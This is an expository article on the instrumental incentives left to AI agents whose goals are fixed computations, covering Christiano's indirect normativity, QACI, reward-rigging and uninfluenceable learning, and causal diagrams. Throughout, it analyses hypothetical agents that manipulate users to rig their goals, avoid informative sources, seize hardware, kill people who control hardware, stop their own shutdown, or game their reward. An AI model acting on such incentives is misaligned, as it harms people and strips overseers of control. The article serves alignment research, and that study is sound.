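# Residual instrumental incentives of agents with mathematically fixed goals

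## Goals defined by a fixed computation

A fixed mathematical goal is one that an AI's designers define as the output of a computation that takes no input from the AI or from anything that happens after the AI starts running. In the best-known proposals, the computation describes hypothetical people, called simulated deliberators, who think at length about what the AI should do, and their conclusion is the goal. These proposals come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend.

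Goals defined by a fixed computation are attractive because nothing the AI does in the physical world changes the computation's output, just as nothing anyone does changes the sum of 12 and 30. An AI with such a goal gains nothing by deceiving or replacing whoever would otherwise tell it what to do. It can still have reasons to gather computing power to work out the goal, to tamper with its own beliefs about the answer, or to remove humans who play no part in the definition. These incentives are residual in the sense that they remain when the AI has no physical means of changing its goal.

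### Expected utility and logical uncertainty

Most arguments on the subject assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and for each available action a it has a probability P(w | a) that the action leads to world w. It takes the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all worlds w.

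An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a goal, not because it is valuable in itself. If the agent's utility function U counts only finished bridges, steel has no value in itself, but the agent has an instrumental incentive to acquire it if having steel makes finished bridges more likely. This incentive follows from U without anyone having to program it in.

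In the textbook case, the agent knows its U and is uncertain only about the world. An agent with a fixed mathematical goal may also be uncertain about U, even though U is a matter of pure mathematics. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on proposals of this kind, compares such a goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition fits on one line and specifies exactly one number, but nobody knows what that number is. It would have almost 4 × 10^29 decimal digits. The prime number theorem easily shows that it is close to 2^(2^100) divided by 8.8 × 10^29. Determining whether it is odd or even is much harder, and an agent without a proof would reasonably assign about a 50% probability to each.

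Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical question that has a definite answer the agent has not worked out. Standard probability theory is of little help here because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gave the problem its own section in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*.

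An agent can act under logical uncertainty much as it acts under any other kind. Suppose its goal is the output of a program, and it has narrowed the possible outputs down to a few candidate utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with credence pᵢ in each. It can then maximize

EU(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Σ P(w | a) × Uᵢ(w).

An agent might have two candidates for its goal, with credences 0.7 and 0.3, and a choice between two plans. Under the more probable candidate, plan A has an expected utility of 0.6 and plan B has 0.9. Under the other, plan A has 0.8 and plan B has 0. Plan A's overall expected utility is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, and plan B's is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63, so the agent picks A even though B is better under the more probable candidate. An agent that does not know its goal can therefore act right away, and it will tend to hedge.

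### Why designers want a fixed goal

Writing human values directly into a program is hard, and mistakes could have lasting consequences. The usual alternative is to have the AI learn what people want from people. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is learning others. Its existing values affect how willing it is to take on new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process.

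The simplest case is an AI that asks a live user for instructions and then scores itself by how well it meets them. Because some instructions are easier to meet than others, the AI scores higher if it can persuade or threaten the user into giving an easy one, or break into the terminal and type the reply itself. Reinforcement learners, which programmers train to maximize a reward signal, have the same problem in a purer form. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes them from AIs whose utility function places value on states of affairs, because an agent that aims only at expected reward may hijack its own reward function.

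One reply is to change how the AI interprets the user's words. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reward learner that cares about hearing the word has an incentive to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, so a trick would only make the evidence less reliable. A commenter objected that the owner's labels are all the training data there is, so a machine could just as well conclude that forcing the owner to say "friendly" is what makes an action good. The response was that this depends on the machine's model of the situation. Forcing the owner to say the word works if the machine believes the word makes the action good, but achieves nothing if it believes the owner says the word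 because the action is good.

Both sides have a point here. Value learning does remove the incentive to manipulate, but only in an agent that has learned the right causal story, and the labels alone do not guarantee that. A fixed goal moves the protection from what the agent happens to learn into what the designers define. Whatever the user says after launch may be evidence about the output of the computation, but it is never an input to it. (A goal that no policy of the agent can causally change is called uninfluenceable.)

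### Christiano's formalization of indirect normativity

Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The designers specify a process that would find out what is good and direct the AI to follow the result, instead of listing what is good themselves. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned this idea into a definite mathematical object, and most later work on fixed goals builds on it.

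First, researchers put a person in a controlled setting and record in high resolution all of the person's inputs (what they see and hear) and outputs. This is the only step of the construction that has to happen in the real world. The recording is a long string of digits, which the designers copy into the definition as a constant.

Next, the definition picks out the simplest program that reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs, where "simplest" means roughly the shortest in some agreed programming language. This condition is needed because infinitely many programs fit any finite recording. One of them is a table of the recorded inputs and outputs, which is as long as the recording and gives no output for any other input. A program that captures how the person thinks also gives outputs for new inputs, and it can be much shorter than the table if the recording is long enough.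 The hope is that the shortest program is of this second kind, in effect a mathematical description of the person.

The definition then supplies that program with different inputs. The hypothetical person is in a simulated setting with an extremely powerful computer, on which he can create copies of himself. He has as long as he needs, even centuries, to reflect on what is valuable, and he can consult the copies, do science or design better ways of thinking. At the end he reports a utility function, which is by definition the AI's utility function U.

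Nobody has to run this simulation, and no foreseeable hardware could. The AI instead acts on its best guesses about U, just as a mathematician can say a good deal about the primes below 2^(2^100) without counting them. Some guesses are easy. For example, a thoughtful person with centuries to reflect would very probably not report that everyone should suffer as much as possible.

Critics have questioned the step from the recording to the person. *Human minds are fragile*, a forum post, argues that slight damage to a brain can transform someone's moral intuitions, so a slightly wrong model of a brain might reach monstrous conclusions. Christiano replied in the comments that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if small differences in the brain produce large differences in behavior, observing the behavior quickly rules out the wrong models. He added that the designers should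 not read values directly off the model anyway, and that the model only has to be good enough to carry out an indirect instruction, such as doing whatever people want, which is robust to small errors. This is a fair answer for the kind of situation that was recorded. It is weaker for a mind that spends centuries among its own copies, since no recording contains anything like that, and two programs that agree on every recorded hour could diverge over the first simulated decade.

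*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different objection, that the technical choices hide moral ones. For example, hunger makes people think less clearly and give less to others, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people sympathize with those who suffer, which is a reason to keep it in. The length of the simulation can also be a moral choice. If the person's views settle down in the long run, the exact stopping time hardly matters, but if they don't, choosing when to stop means choosing which values to use. Fixing the definition mathematically ensures that it has exactly one output, but doesn't ensure that the output is good.

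Christiano did not think the construction was an adequate solution to the AI control problem, the problem of keeping a very capable AI to what its builders intend. But he thought it was the first precisely specified goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. In the comment on fragile minds, he wrote that the boxed human and the simplest matching program were never really necessary and that later proposals had mostly superseded them. He considered the essay's other idea more important. It was "explicit" extrapolation, which works out a person's considered values by asking what that person would actually do in a favorable environment.

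### QACI

The most detailed later design, from the research organization Orthogonal, keeps the favorable environment and replaces the boxed human. Orthogonal aims to build a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes any formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. Its candidate for the goal is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). Tamsin Leake explained the idea in a dialogue between fictional characters, and Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics.

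Christiano's definition reconstructs a person from a recording. QACI instead picks out a person who existed at a particular time and place, and defines the goal by how that person would have answered a question they were never asked.

1. Some time before the launch of the AI, someone generates a very large file of random bits, perhaps several gigabytes, on an ordinary computer. Leake calls any such piece of data a "blob". A random string of that length almost certainly occurs nowhere else, so it can serve as a marker for one spot in one world.
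2. A person reads the file straight away. In reality it contains noise. If it had contained a legible question, the person would have thought about it and stored an answer in a second block of data.
3. Later, the builders launch the AI. Its goal is a formula that contains the random file as a constant.
4. The formula describes a world just like the real one up to that moment, except that the file contains a chosen question in place of the noise. Leake and Persson suggest a plain request for a good scoring of actions, with zeros to fill up the rest of the file.
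5. The formula locates the person's answer in the future of that altered world. A digital signature, which the person computes from the answer and the question together, makes the answer recognizable.
6. The answer is itself a piece of mathematics. It defines a function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

The main difficulty is defining mathematically what it means to swap the contents of one file and leave the rest of the world unchanged. Leake and Persson do this with pairs of programs. The program f splits a complete state of the world into the block of data and everything else, which they call τ. The program g combines τ with any block of the same length to produce a state of the world. If q is the random file and q′ the substituted question, then f turns the real world into (q, τ), and g turns (q′, τ) into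 the altered one. A pair qualifies only if f recovers (b, τ) from g(b, τ) for every possible block b. Many strange pairs pass this test, so the definition gives more weight to pairs that are simple, run fast, and produce an altered world that shares as much of its past as possible with the real one. A pair that amounts to overwriting one stretch of memory on one laptop should do well on all three criteria.

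The formula does not say which universe the AI lives in either. It ranges over all computable universes, again with more weight for simpler ones, and over all the places in each where the files might be. In the simplest version the final score of an action is a weighted average,

Score(a) = Σ mₕ × uₕ(a), summed over all hypotheses h,

where h is a hypothesis about the universe and the location of the files, mₕ is its weight, and uₕ is the scoring function that the person would return if h were true. Leake and Persson have not settled on the average. They also consider a bargaining rule, which would make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others.

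One answer from one person after brief thought would be a weak basis for anything important. Leake therefore lets the answer be used as the next question, so that the same person at the same desk reads the notes from an earlier session and continues from there. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase that marks it as final. The mathematical definition can therefore extend a short stretch of one person's life into a period of reflection of any length, which was the purpose of Christiano's simulated setting.

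QACI takes its answer from a time before the AI existed. This avoids a problem raised by a character in Leake's dialogue, who objects that an AI can already question a user through an ordinary interface, and that such an AI hijacks the user or the interface to get the answer that makes its job easiest. The formula contains a second file, which the builders make after the question and before the launch, and it counts only locations where that file lies in the question's future. *QACI: the problem of blob location* requires the question to come first in the causal order, then the answer, then the AI. This order also guards against rivals that might plant false answers for the formula to find. The AI does not word the question either, because it could choose one that scrambles the person's judgment. The first question is always the same, and every later one comes from the person.

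Leake argues that a goal that depends on someone's past answer need not freeze the values of one year forever, because people want to freeze only the standards by which they are willing to change their minds. A reasonable person, asked in the interval what the future should be like, would not demand that everyone watch the favorite television show of the day, and would more likely ask that people stay free to reflect and revise their values. That is plausible for a reasonable person, but it makes the whole design depend on who is chosen. A builder who chooses badly cannot correct the mistake after launch, because the feature that prevents the AI from altering the goal also applies to the builder.

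Leake concedes that nobody could compute the formula but argues that nobody needs to. Strictly speaking, knowing whether an acquaintance is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the Pope's uncle would require computing the history of the universe up to that acquaintance, yet people guess well without doing so. The AI likewise holds beliefs about what the parts of the formula evaluate to. All the logical uncertainty is in those beliefs, since the formula itself has one true value. Leake makes the program behind the formula deterministic and has it ignore all input so that the AI cannot influence the true result.

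The goal may be less strictly fixed in the formal version. The AI needs a large body of data to work out where it is, and Leake and Persson suggest that the data might not all exist in advance. A program could fetch pieces from outside sources, such as the internet, whenever the AI looks them up, while the AI treats the whole collection as if it had always been there. If those pieces also enter the formula, the goal depends on events after the launch and is no longer strictly fixed.

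QACI has not been built. Leake and Persson believe their version fills in most of the critical details. It specifies a goal but does not explain how to build an AI that would sincerely search for a high-scoring action, which Leake treats as a separate and still difficult problem.

### Answer-only goals and world-scoring goals

Christiano's construction and QACI both derive a goal from idealized human reflection. The hypothetical person in Christiano's construction reports a utility function over worlds, while the one in QACI returns a function over actions, which are strings of bits that the AI outputs.

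A world-scoring goal is a fixed goal whose computation scores whole states or histories of the world. An answer-only goal is a fixed goal that scores only the agent's output, such as a proof or a chosen action. A goal is world-scoring if its score can change while the agent's output stays the same, and answer-only otherwise.

Suppose two AIs print the same command, but one worked it out on the server its builders gave it, while the other first seized every data center on the continent to check its reasoning. Under QACI they get the same score because the command is the same. Under Christiano's goal the scores differ because U applies to the whole world, including the seizures, and the simulated deliberator would probably rate the second world lower. An answer-only goal thus gives the AI no reason to want anything from the world for its own sake or to spare anything in it. Leake acknowledges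 that the AI is not told to care about the world it is in and would, if it could, take the world over for its computing power, which is why the design confines the AI in a box with a single output. A world-scoring goal gives the AI a stake in everything that happens, for as long as anything happens, and what it spares depends on what it believes the computation's output to be.

QACI's formula assigns scores to strings of bits, and the state of the world at the time of output does not affect those scores. This is easy to misread because the formula refers to the world so often. It describes universes, laptops and a person at a desk, who will presumably rate actions by what they would do to the world. All of this helps determine the scores.

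Christiano's later writing considers both goals that score worlds and goals that score actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, he defines the utility U(w) of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected utility. He also considers a system that maximizes the expected value of a function U′(a) of actions, and leaves open whether this is a satisfactory substitute for maximizing the expected value of U(w). Leake and Persson considered moving from actions to a utility function over worlds, but decided against it for now. They write that it would not obviously help and would not make the formula any easier for the AI to guess at. The Alignment Research Center also leaves open whether to score actions or worlds. It lists, among the things its program needs, a mathematically well-defined function, which may be slow and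 impractical, that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs "or perhaps states of the world". It wants to use this function as a standard for training models rather than as an agent's own goal.

A single plan can involve both kinds of goal. QACI's AI has an answer-only goal and returns one action. Leake expects that this action will almost certainly be a program that builds and launches a second, more capable AI, which then acts in the world over time and protects its own goal from change. The winning action determines the second AI's goal, which is likely to be world-scoring if the person in the interval rates actions by their effects on the world.

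## What a fixed definition removes and what it leaves

Researchers first defined what it means for an agent to have no influence over its goal by studying agents that learn their goals from people. A fixed mathematical goal is the limiting case of their definitions.

### Learning a goal while acting on it

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each possibility 50% credence, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which value is correct, and it will fully accept their answer.

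Suppose the agent has already worked out that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, causes three deaths and gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, it would give up some utility to hear the answer.

This agent isn't missing any information, since it knows what the programmers would say. The trouble is that its values change only if it hears them say it, and it controls whether that happens. Armstrong's remedy borrows a rule from probability theory. A consistent reasoner can't expect future evidence to move a belief in a particular direction, because a reasoner who expected that should have moved the belief already. Armstrong requires the same of values. If C(u) means that u is the correct utility function,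 then for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics", and shows that it is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easy before choosing. It plans to make the easy thing and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to reveal that the hard thing is the right one. The agent would then make one of the hard thing, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the source. Yet its expected credence that cake, one of the two things, is right is 50% either way, so the equation holds. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact, including "cake is easy". He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this.

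### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalized the problem as two properties. It describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that the process gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with. Let R̄(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if the sum

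Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h), over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true from every point partway through a history.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function. This means that there is a fixed rule η giving the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, and that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h), over all environments μ.

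The agent's actions can then only reveal which environment it is in, and therefore what its reward function is.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The properties of this way of learning depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's beliefs | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
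|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same settled fact |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the career, but not in a direction the child can predict |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Determines the career |

The second case is influenceable because the child's choice of which parent to ask can change the result within the same world. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so any rule η would have to assign banking to that world. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so η would also have to assign medicine to that world, and no rule can assign both.

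A riggable agent will even accept a loss under every one of its possible reward functions. If asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty, the child in the third row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid world with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. When both parents would have said "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own count, but −0.1 under the reward function the parents would have given it. An uninfluenceable agent in the same world fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

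Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it will want its own side to lose. The learning process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether or not it reverses the goal. A sensible agent still reverses it, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

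Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from steering its goal, but it doesn't make the goal sensible. Two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal behavior, so the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess player also throws the game. The reward functions in such a counterpart can also be strange. For the second row of the table, one of them is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

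The paper also gives a general recipe for making a learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. Designers can prevent this by referring instead to what someone wrote an hour ago, or to what someone would have written in an hour if the agent had never been switched on. In the second case, the agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there. QACI uses both safe forms, since the person's answer is counterfactual and comes before the launch.

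With a fixed mathematical goal, η gives probability 1 to the same goal in every physical environment, because the output of a computation doesn't depend on the environment. The definitions assume an agent that can calculate every probability, and such an agent would know its fixed goal from the start. To cover an agent with logical uncertainty, μ has to stand for a physical environment together with a candidate output of the computation. Armstrong and colleagues note that any learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to get a great deal right in advance.

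### The causal diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, and arrows for direct causal influence. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, the agent has this incentive for a variable X if its decision could change its utility through its effect on X alone. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

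In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designers can remove this causal path from posts through opinions to reward by instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. A fixed mathematical goal removes a causal path in much the same way.

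The diagram for an agent with such a goal starts with a decision and ends with a score, with four nodes in between: the agent's hardware, its stored belief about the answer, the people around it and its final output. The decision has arrows to the hardware, the belief and the people. The people affect the hardware because they can add to it, use it for something else or switch it off. The hardware affects the belief because more calculation gives better estimates. The belief affects the output, which affects the score. If the goal is world-scoring, the hardware and the people also have arrows directly to the score, because they are part of the world being scored.

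The last node is the answer itself, the output of the fixed computation. It has an arrow to the score, and another to the belief, since correct calculation tracks the answer. No arrow leads into it. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive for the answer, and this holds however capable it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a paper on intention in AI systems, makes the general point: *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that without a path from a decision to a variable, the agent cannot cause any outcome of that variable, on purpose or by accident. (This concerns causes only. If the computation models the agent, its output can depend on the agent's decision in another way, through logical control.)

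Three kinds of path remain:

- decision → hardware → belief → output → score
- decision → belief → output → score
- decision → people → hardware → belief → output → score

These correspond to gathering computing power, changing one's own beliefs and removing people. However, a path does not prove that an incentive exists. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can only rule incentives out, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is.

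Suppose an answer-only goal gives 1 point for correctly stating whether the number of primes below some large bound is odd or even. An agent that guesses expects 0.5 points. Its expected score stays at 0.5 if it threatens the person who chose the question, or if it overwrites its stored credence so that it feels certain of "odd". Getting enough hardware to finish the count raises the expected score to nearly 1. If someone plans to switch the machine off halfway through the count, stopping that person is worth just as much.

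The agent gains nothing by overwriting the credence, because the belief affects the score only through what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues give a general rule in their work on reward tampering. If a variable affects utility only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. An agent that scores its plans by the true answer should thus have an incentive to make its beliefs accurate. It gains from tampering with a belief only if the belief also affects the score directly, as when the agent rates a plan by what it will believe afterwards.

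Wanting accurate beliefs can also lead an agent to cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. They add that uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from choosing which reward function it infers, but not from speeding up the inference by undesirable means. The same is true of an agent with a fixed mathematical goal, except that much of what it wants to learn comes from calculation.

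### The unboxed agent and the anvil

Leake boxes QACI's AI because it would otherwise take over the world to get computing power. In the dialogue explaining the design, the designer character adds that the AI would kill everyone and might plausibly also "drop an anvil on its own head" along the way.

The paths above lead the AI to kill people because people control hardware, and the AI could turn whatever they own or use into more hardware. QACI's goal concerns only the answer, so the AI places no value on people that could outweigh this incentive.

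The anvil refers to an older problem in the theory of agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same parts as everything else in it, she is too small to hold a complete model of it, and events in it can alter or destroy her. The paper calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

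The standard mathematical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it never considers an environment that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this is a problem even when nothing threatens the agent's hardware. If the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the first does not consider the true environment.

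*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist that assumes its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. Such an agent could learn that anvils crush computers, but it could not represent the possibility that crushing its own computer would end its choices, because it goes on choosing in every environment it considers. It might therefore drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens.

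An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same laws as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, in an environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the repaired agent from ever learning the pattern. A version that rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 does learn deterministic environments. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and it is unknown whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself.

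Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This lets an AIXI-like agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But the approach still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own hardware or software.

A dualistic agent might learn to avoid anvils, just as people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly avoided falling objects. Suppose engineers interfere harmlessly with the agent's processor, so that it takes some actions it would not have chosen. In the usual extension of AIXI to such cases, the agent learns nothing about itself from this. But an agent that recalculates what it would have chosen, and compares this with what it sees itself do, can learn that physical events corrupt its actions. It could then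 infer that an anvil would corrupt them permanently. This makes the anvil problem look more like a flaw in particular definitions than an inevitable result of dualism, at least if engineers give the agent such lessons before it can do real damage.

The two halves of Leake's prediction are consistent only if the AI is ignorant in a particular way. An agent that does not represent its own hardware has no reason to expand it, but it could still want other computers, just as someone with no theory of the brain can want a calculator. This ignorance can make the agent more fragile without making it safe, because it might seize every data center it could find and fail to protect the one it was running on.

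### When a residual incentive arises

An agent deliberately acts on a residual incentive only if it meets three conditions. It must plan over the physical world, choosing actions by their predicted effects on things like servers and people. It must know that it runs on hardware and that its results depend on that hardware (or, for the weaker motive just described, that other computers can help it). It must also have an option that it can carry out and that beats the alternatives. For example, an agent that can rent a server has little reason to steal one if the theft would probably get it shut down. Leake's box is an attempt to leave the agent without any usable option for acting on the incentive.

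A plain theorem prover seems to meet none of these conditions. It applies rules of inference to formulas until it derives the target formula, and it can take no other kind of action. A chess tree search similarly examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Chess and Go programs became much stronger than any human without trying to kill other programs on the same computer to free up memory. To skeptics, this suggests that theories of goal-directed agents predict too much.

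AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, could in theory be a counterexample. It uses a neural network to guide a tree search, and the tree takes up memory. If the programmers set no limit on the tree's size, or the wrong one, it can fill the computer's memory. Operating systems such as Linux then kill a program to free some up, and it need not be the one that caused the shortage. If another program dies, the search has more room, so AlphaZero evaluates positions more accurately and wins more games. Training could therefore reinforce searching widely early in the game, until the operating system kills another program, and then using the extra memory. AlphaZero would have learned to kill other programs without representing them at all. An evolved tic-tac-toe program once won in a comparable way, by creating a board so large that its opponents crashed when they tried to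 process it.

The AlphaZero story depends heavily on details. The network might be unable to distinguish the benefit of extra memory from noise, and the story is more plausible if the network directly controls how the tree grows. Skeptics reply that a limit on memory would solve the problem, and that a programmer would be more likely to find it by reading the code than by proving theorems about goals.

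The story does show that a system can acquire a resource-grabbing habit without knowing that it runs on hardware. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues likewise leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to act on an instrumental goal. But a habit is less flexible than a plan. If the operator caps the memory, the habit stops working, and the program doesn't look for another way to get more, as an agent that was planning to get memory would.

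A system can develop a habit of acquiring resources only if it learns, its score improves with more resources, and some of its behavior happens to obtain them. A theorem prover that tries proofs in a fixed order doesn't learn, so it won't develop the habit however long it runs. A prover might develop it if it trains its search strategy on its own successes and shares a computer with other programs.

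The comparison with chess is of limited use for the goals that Christiano and Leake propose. A chess program's designers can specify its whole world in advance, but an agent with Christiano's goal has to rate physical worlds and therefore plan over them. QACI's goal is answer-only, like a theorem prover's, but to estimate the value of its formula well, the AI needs detailed knowledge of the physical world, probably including the kind of machine it runs on. Whether it also has a motive to seize such machines depends on how it searches for an answer. A system that compares only candidate outputs may never use that knowledge to get more hardware, but one that also plans how to carry out its own calculations has a strong reason to do so.

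## Gathering computing power to work out the goal

An agent with a fixed mathematical goal can usually raise its expected score by calculating more, which gives it an incentive to acquire hardware, energy and time. This is the oldest residual incentive in the literature, and it goes back to a thought experiment about a machine whose only task is mathematical.

### The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

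The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about where a particular function equals zero, and it has many consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. In the thought experiment, someone asks a very capable AI to prove or disprove the hypothesis. The AI judges that existing computers are too weak, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, but says only that he once suggested it. An entry on the Alignment Forum website calls Minsky a possible source. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls Minsky making the point about a different task around 1990, when he remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a subgoal. Minsky (1984) warned more generally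 in print that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding exactly how our wishes will be carried out.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the Riemann version at length. An AI trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and humanity dies in the process. Yudkowsky thought this could happen in two ways. In the first, the AI might be solving the hypothesis as a step toward a larger goal, such as fulfilling people's requests, and fail to look far enough ahead to see that it was about to defeat that goal. He did not worry much about this, since an AI clever enough to convert the solar system should be clever enough to notice, and smaller mistakes of the same type would show up in the laboratory first.

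Alternatively, the designers might make settling the hypothesis the AI's ultimate goal. The AI then makes no mistake when it destroys the solar system, because it loses nothing it values. The goal leaves out the designers' reasons for wanting an answer, which include having someone around to hear it. Yudkowsky thought that only extreme recklessness would lead anyone to build such an AI. But an answer-only goal has this structure, and QACI's designers chose it deliberately, relying on a box to contain the resulting AI. Christiano's goal includes the designers' reasons, since U scores the whole world, but the AI still has to work out enough of U to know what they are.

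Yudkowsky noted that an AI that places no value on the present arrangement of matter would convert the whole solar system into computing hardware even if this helped with its goal only very slightly. Alignment Forum's *Computronium* gives two conditions for this. More computing has to help with the goal, and building computers must not use up matter, time or effort that would help more in some other way. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that wants bridges, since steel that goes into computers can't go into bridges. An agent that wants only the answer to a mathematical question has no competing use for the steel.

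Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent has no reason to go on existing after it reaches a goal that no later event can undo. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the agent can never be certain it has reached the goal. A sensible Bayesian agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, Bostrom writes in a passage quoted in a summary of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI that wants a million paperclips would therefore keep making them after the millionth, or build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have miscounted. The designers could ask for a 95% probability of success instead of certainty, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees that the AI would reach 95% by modest means.

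This argument applies even when the AI has a mathematical proof, because its memory or the program that checked the proof might be faulty. But the remaining doubt gives the AI a reason to acquire hardware only if the hardware would reduce that doubt enough to justify the attempt. A million more processors running the same faulty checker would not reduce it. The argument therefore needs an account of how much an additional calculation is worth, which matters even more for goals that nobody could ever finish computing.

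### The "eat the universe" exchange

Christiano's goal is one of these. In a 2012 online discussion of his formalization, one reader objected that it was an overly elaborate way to solve the problem. The reader thought it would make sense only for someone who had very little time but enough computing power to run many simulated researchers.

Another reader replied that such computing power was unnecessary, because a self-improving AI could start on weak hardware and reason about the output of program X, which defines its goal, without running it. A third participant accepted this in principle but thought the AI might have to run X in practice, and might then "eat the universe" to get the computing power.

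These two claims are compatible. The AI can act on a guess about X, as the reply maintains, and it may also expect to do better with a less uncertain guess. Reasoning about X is a calculation, so it needs hardware too. The reply shows that the AI can do something useful without first acquiring the universe's resources, but not at what point it would stop wanting more computing power.

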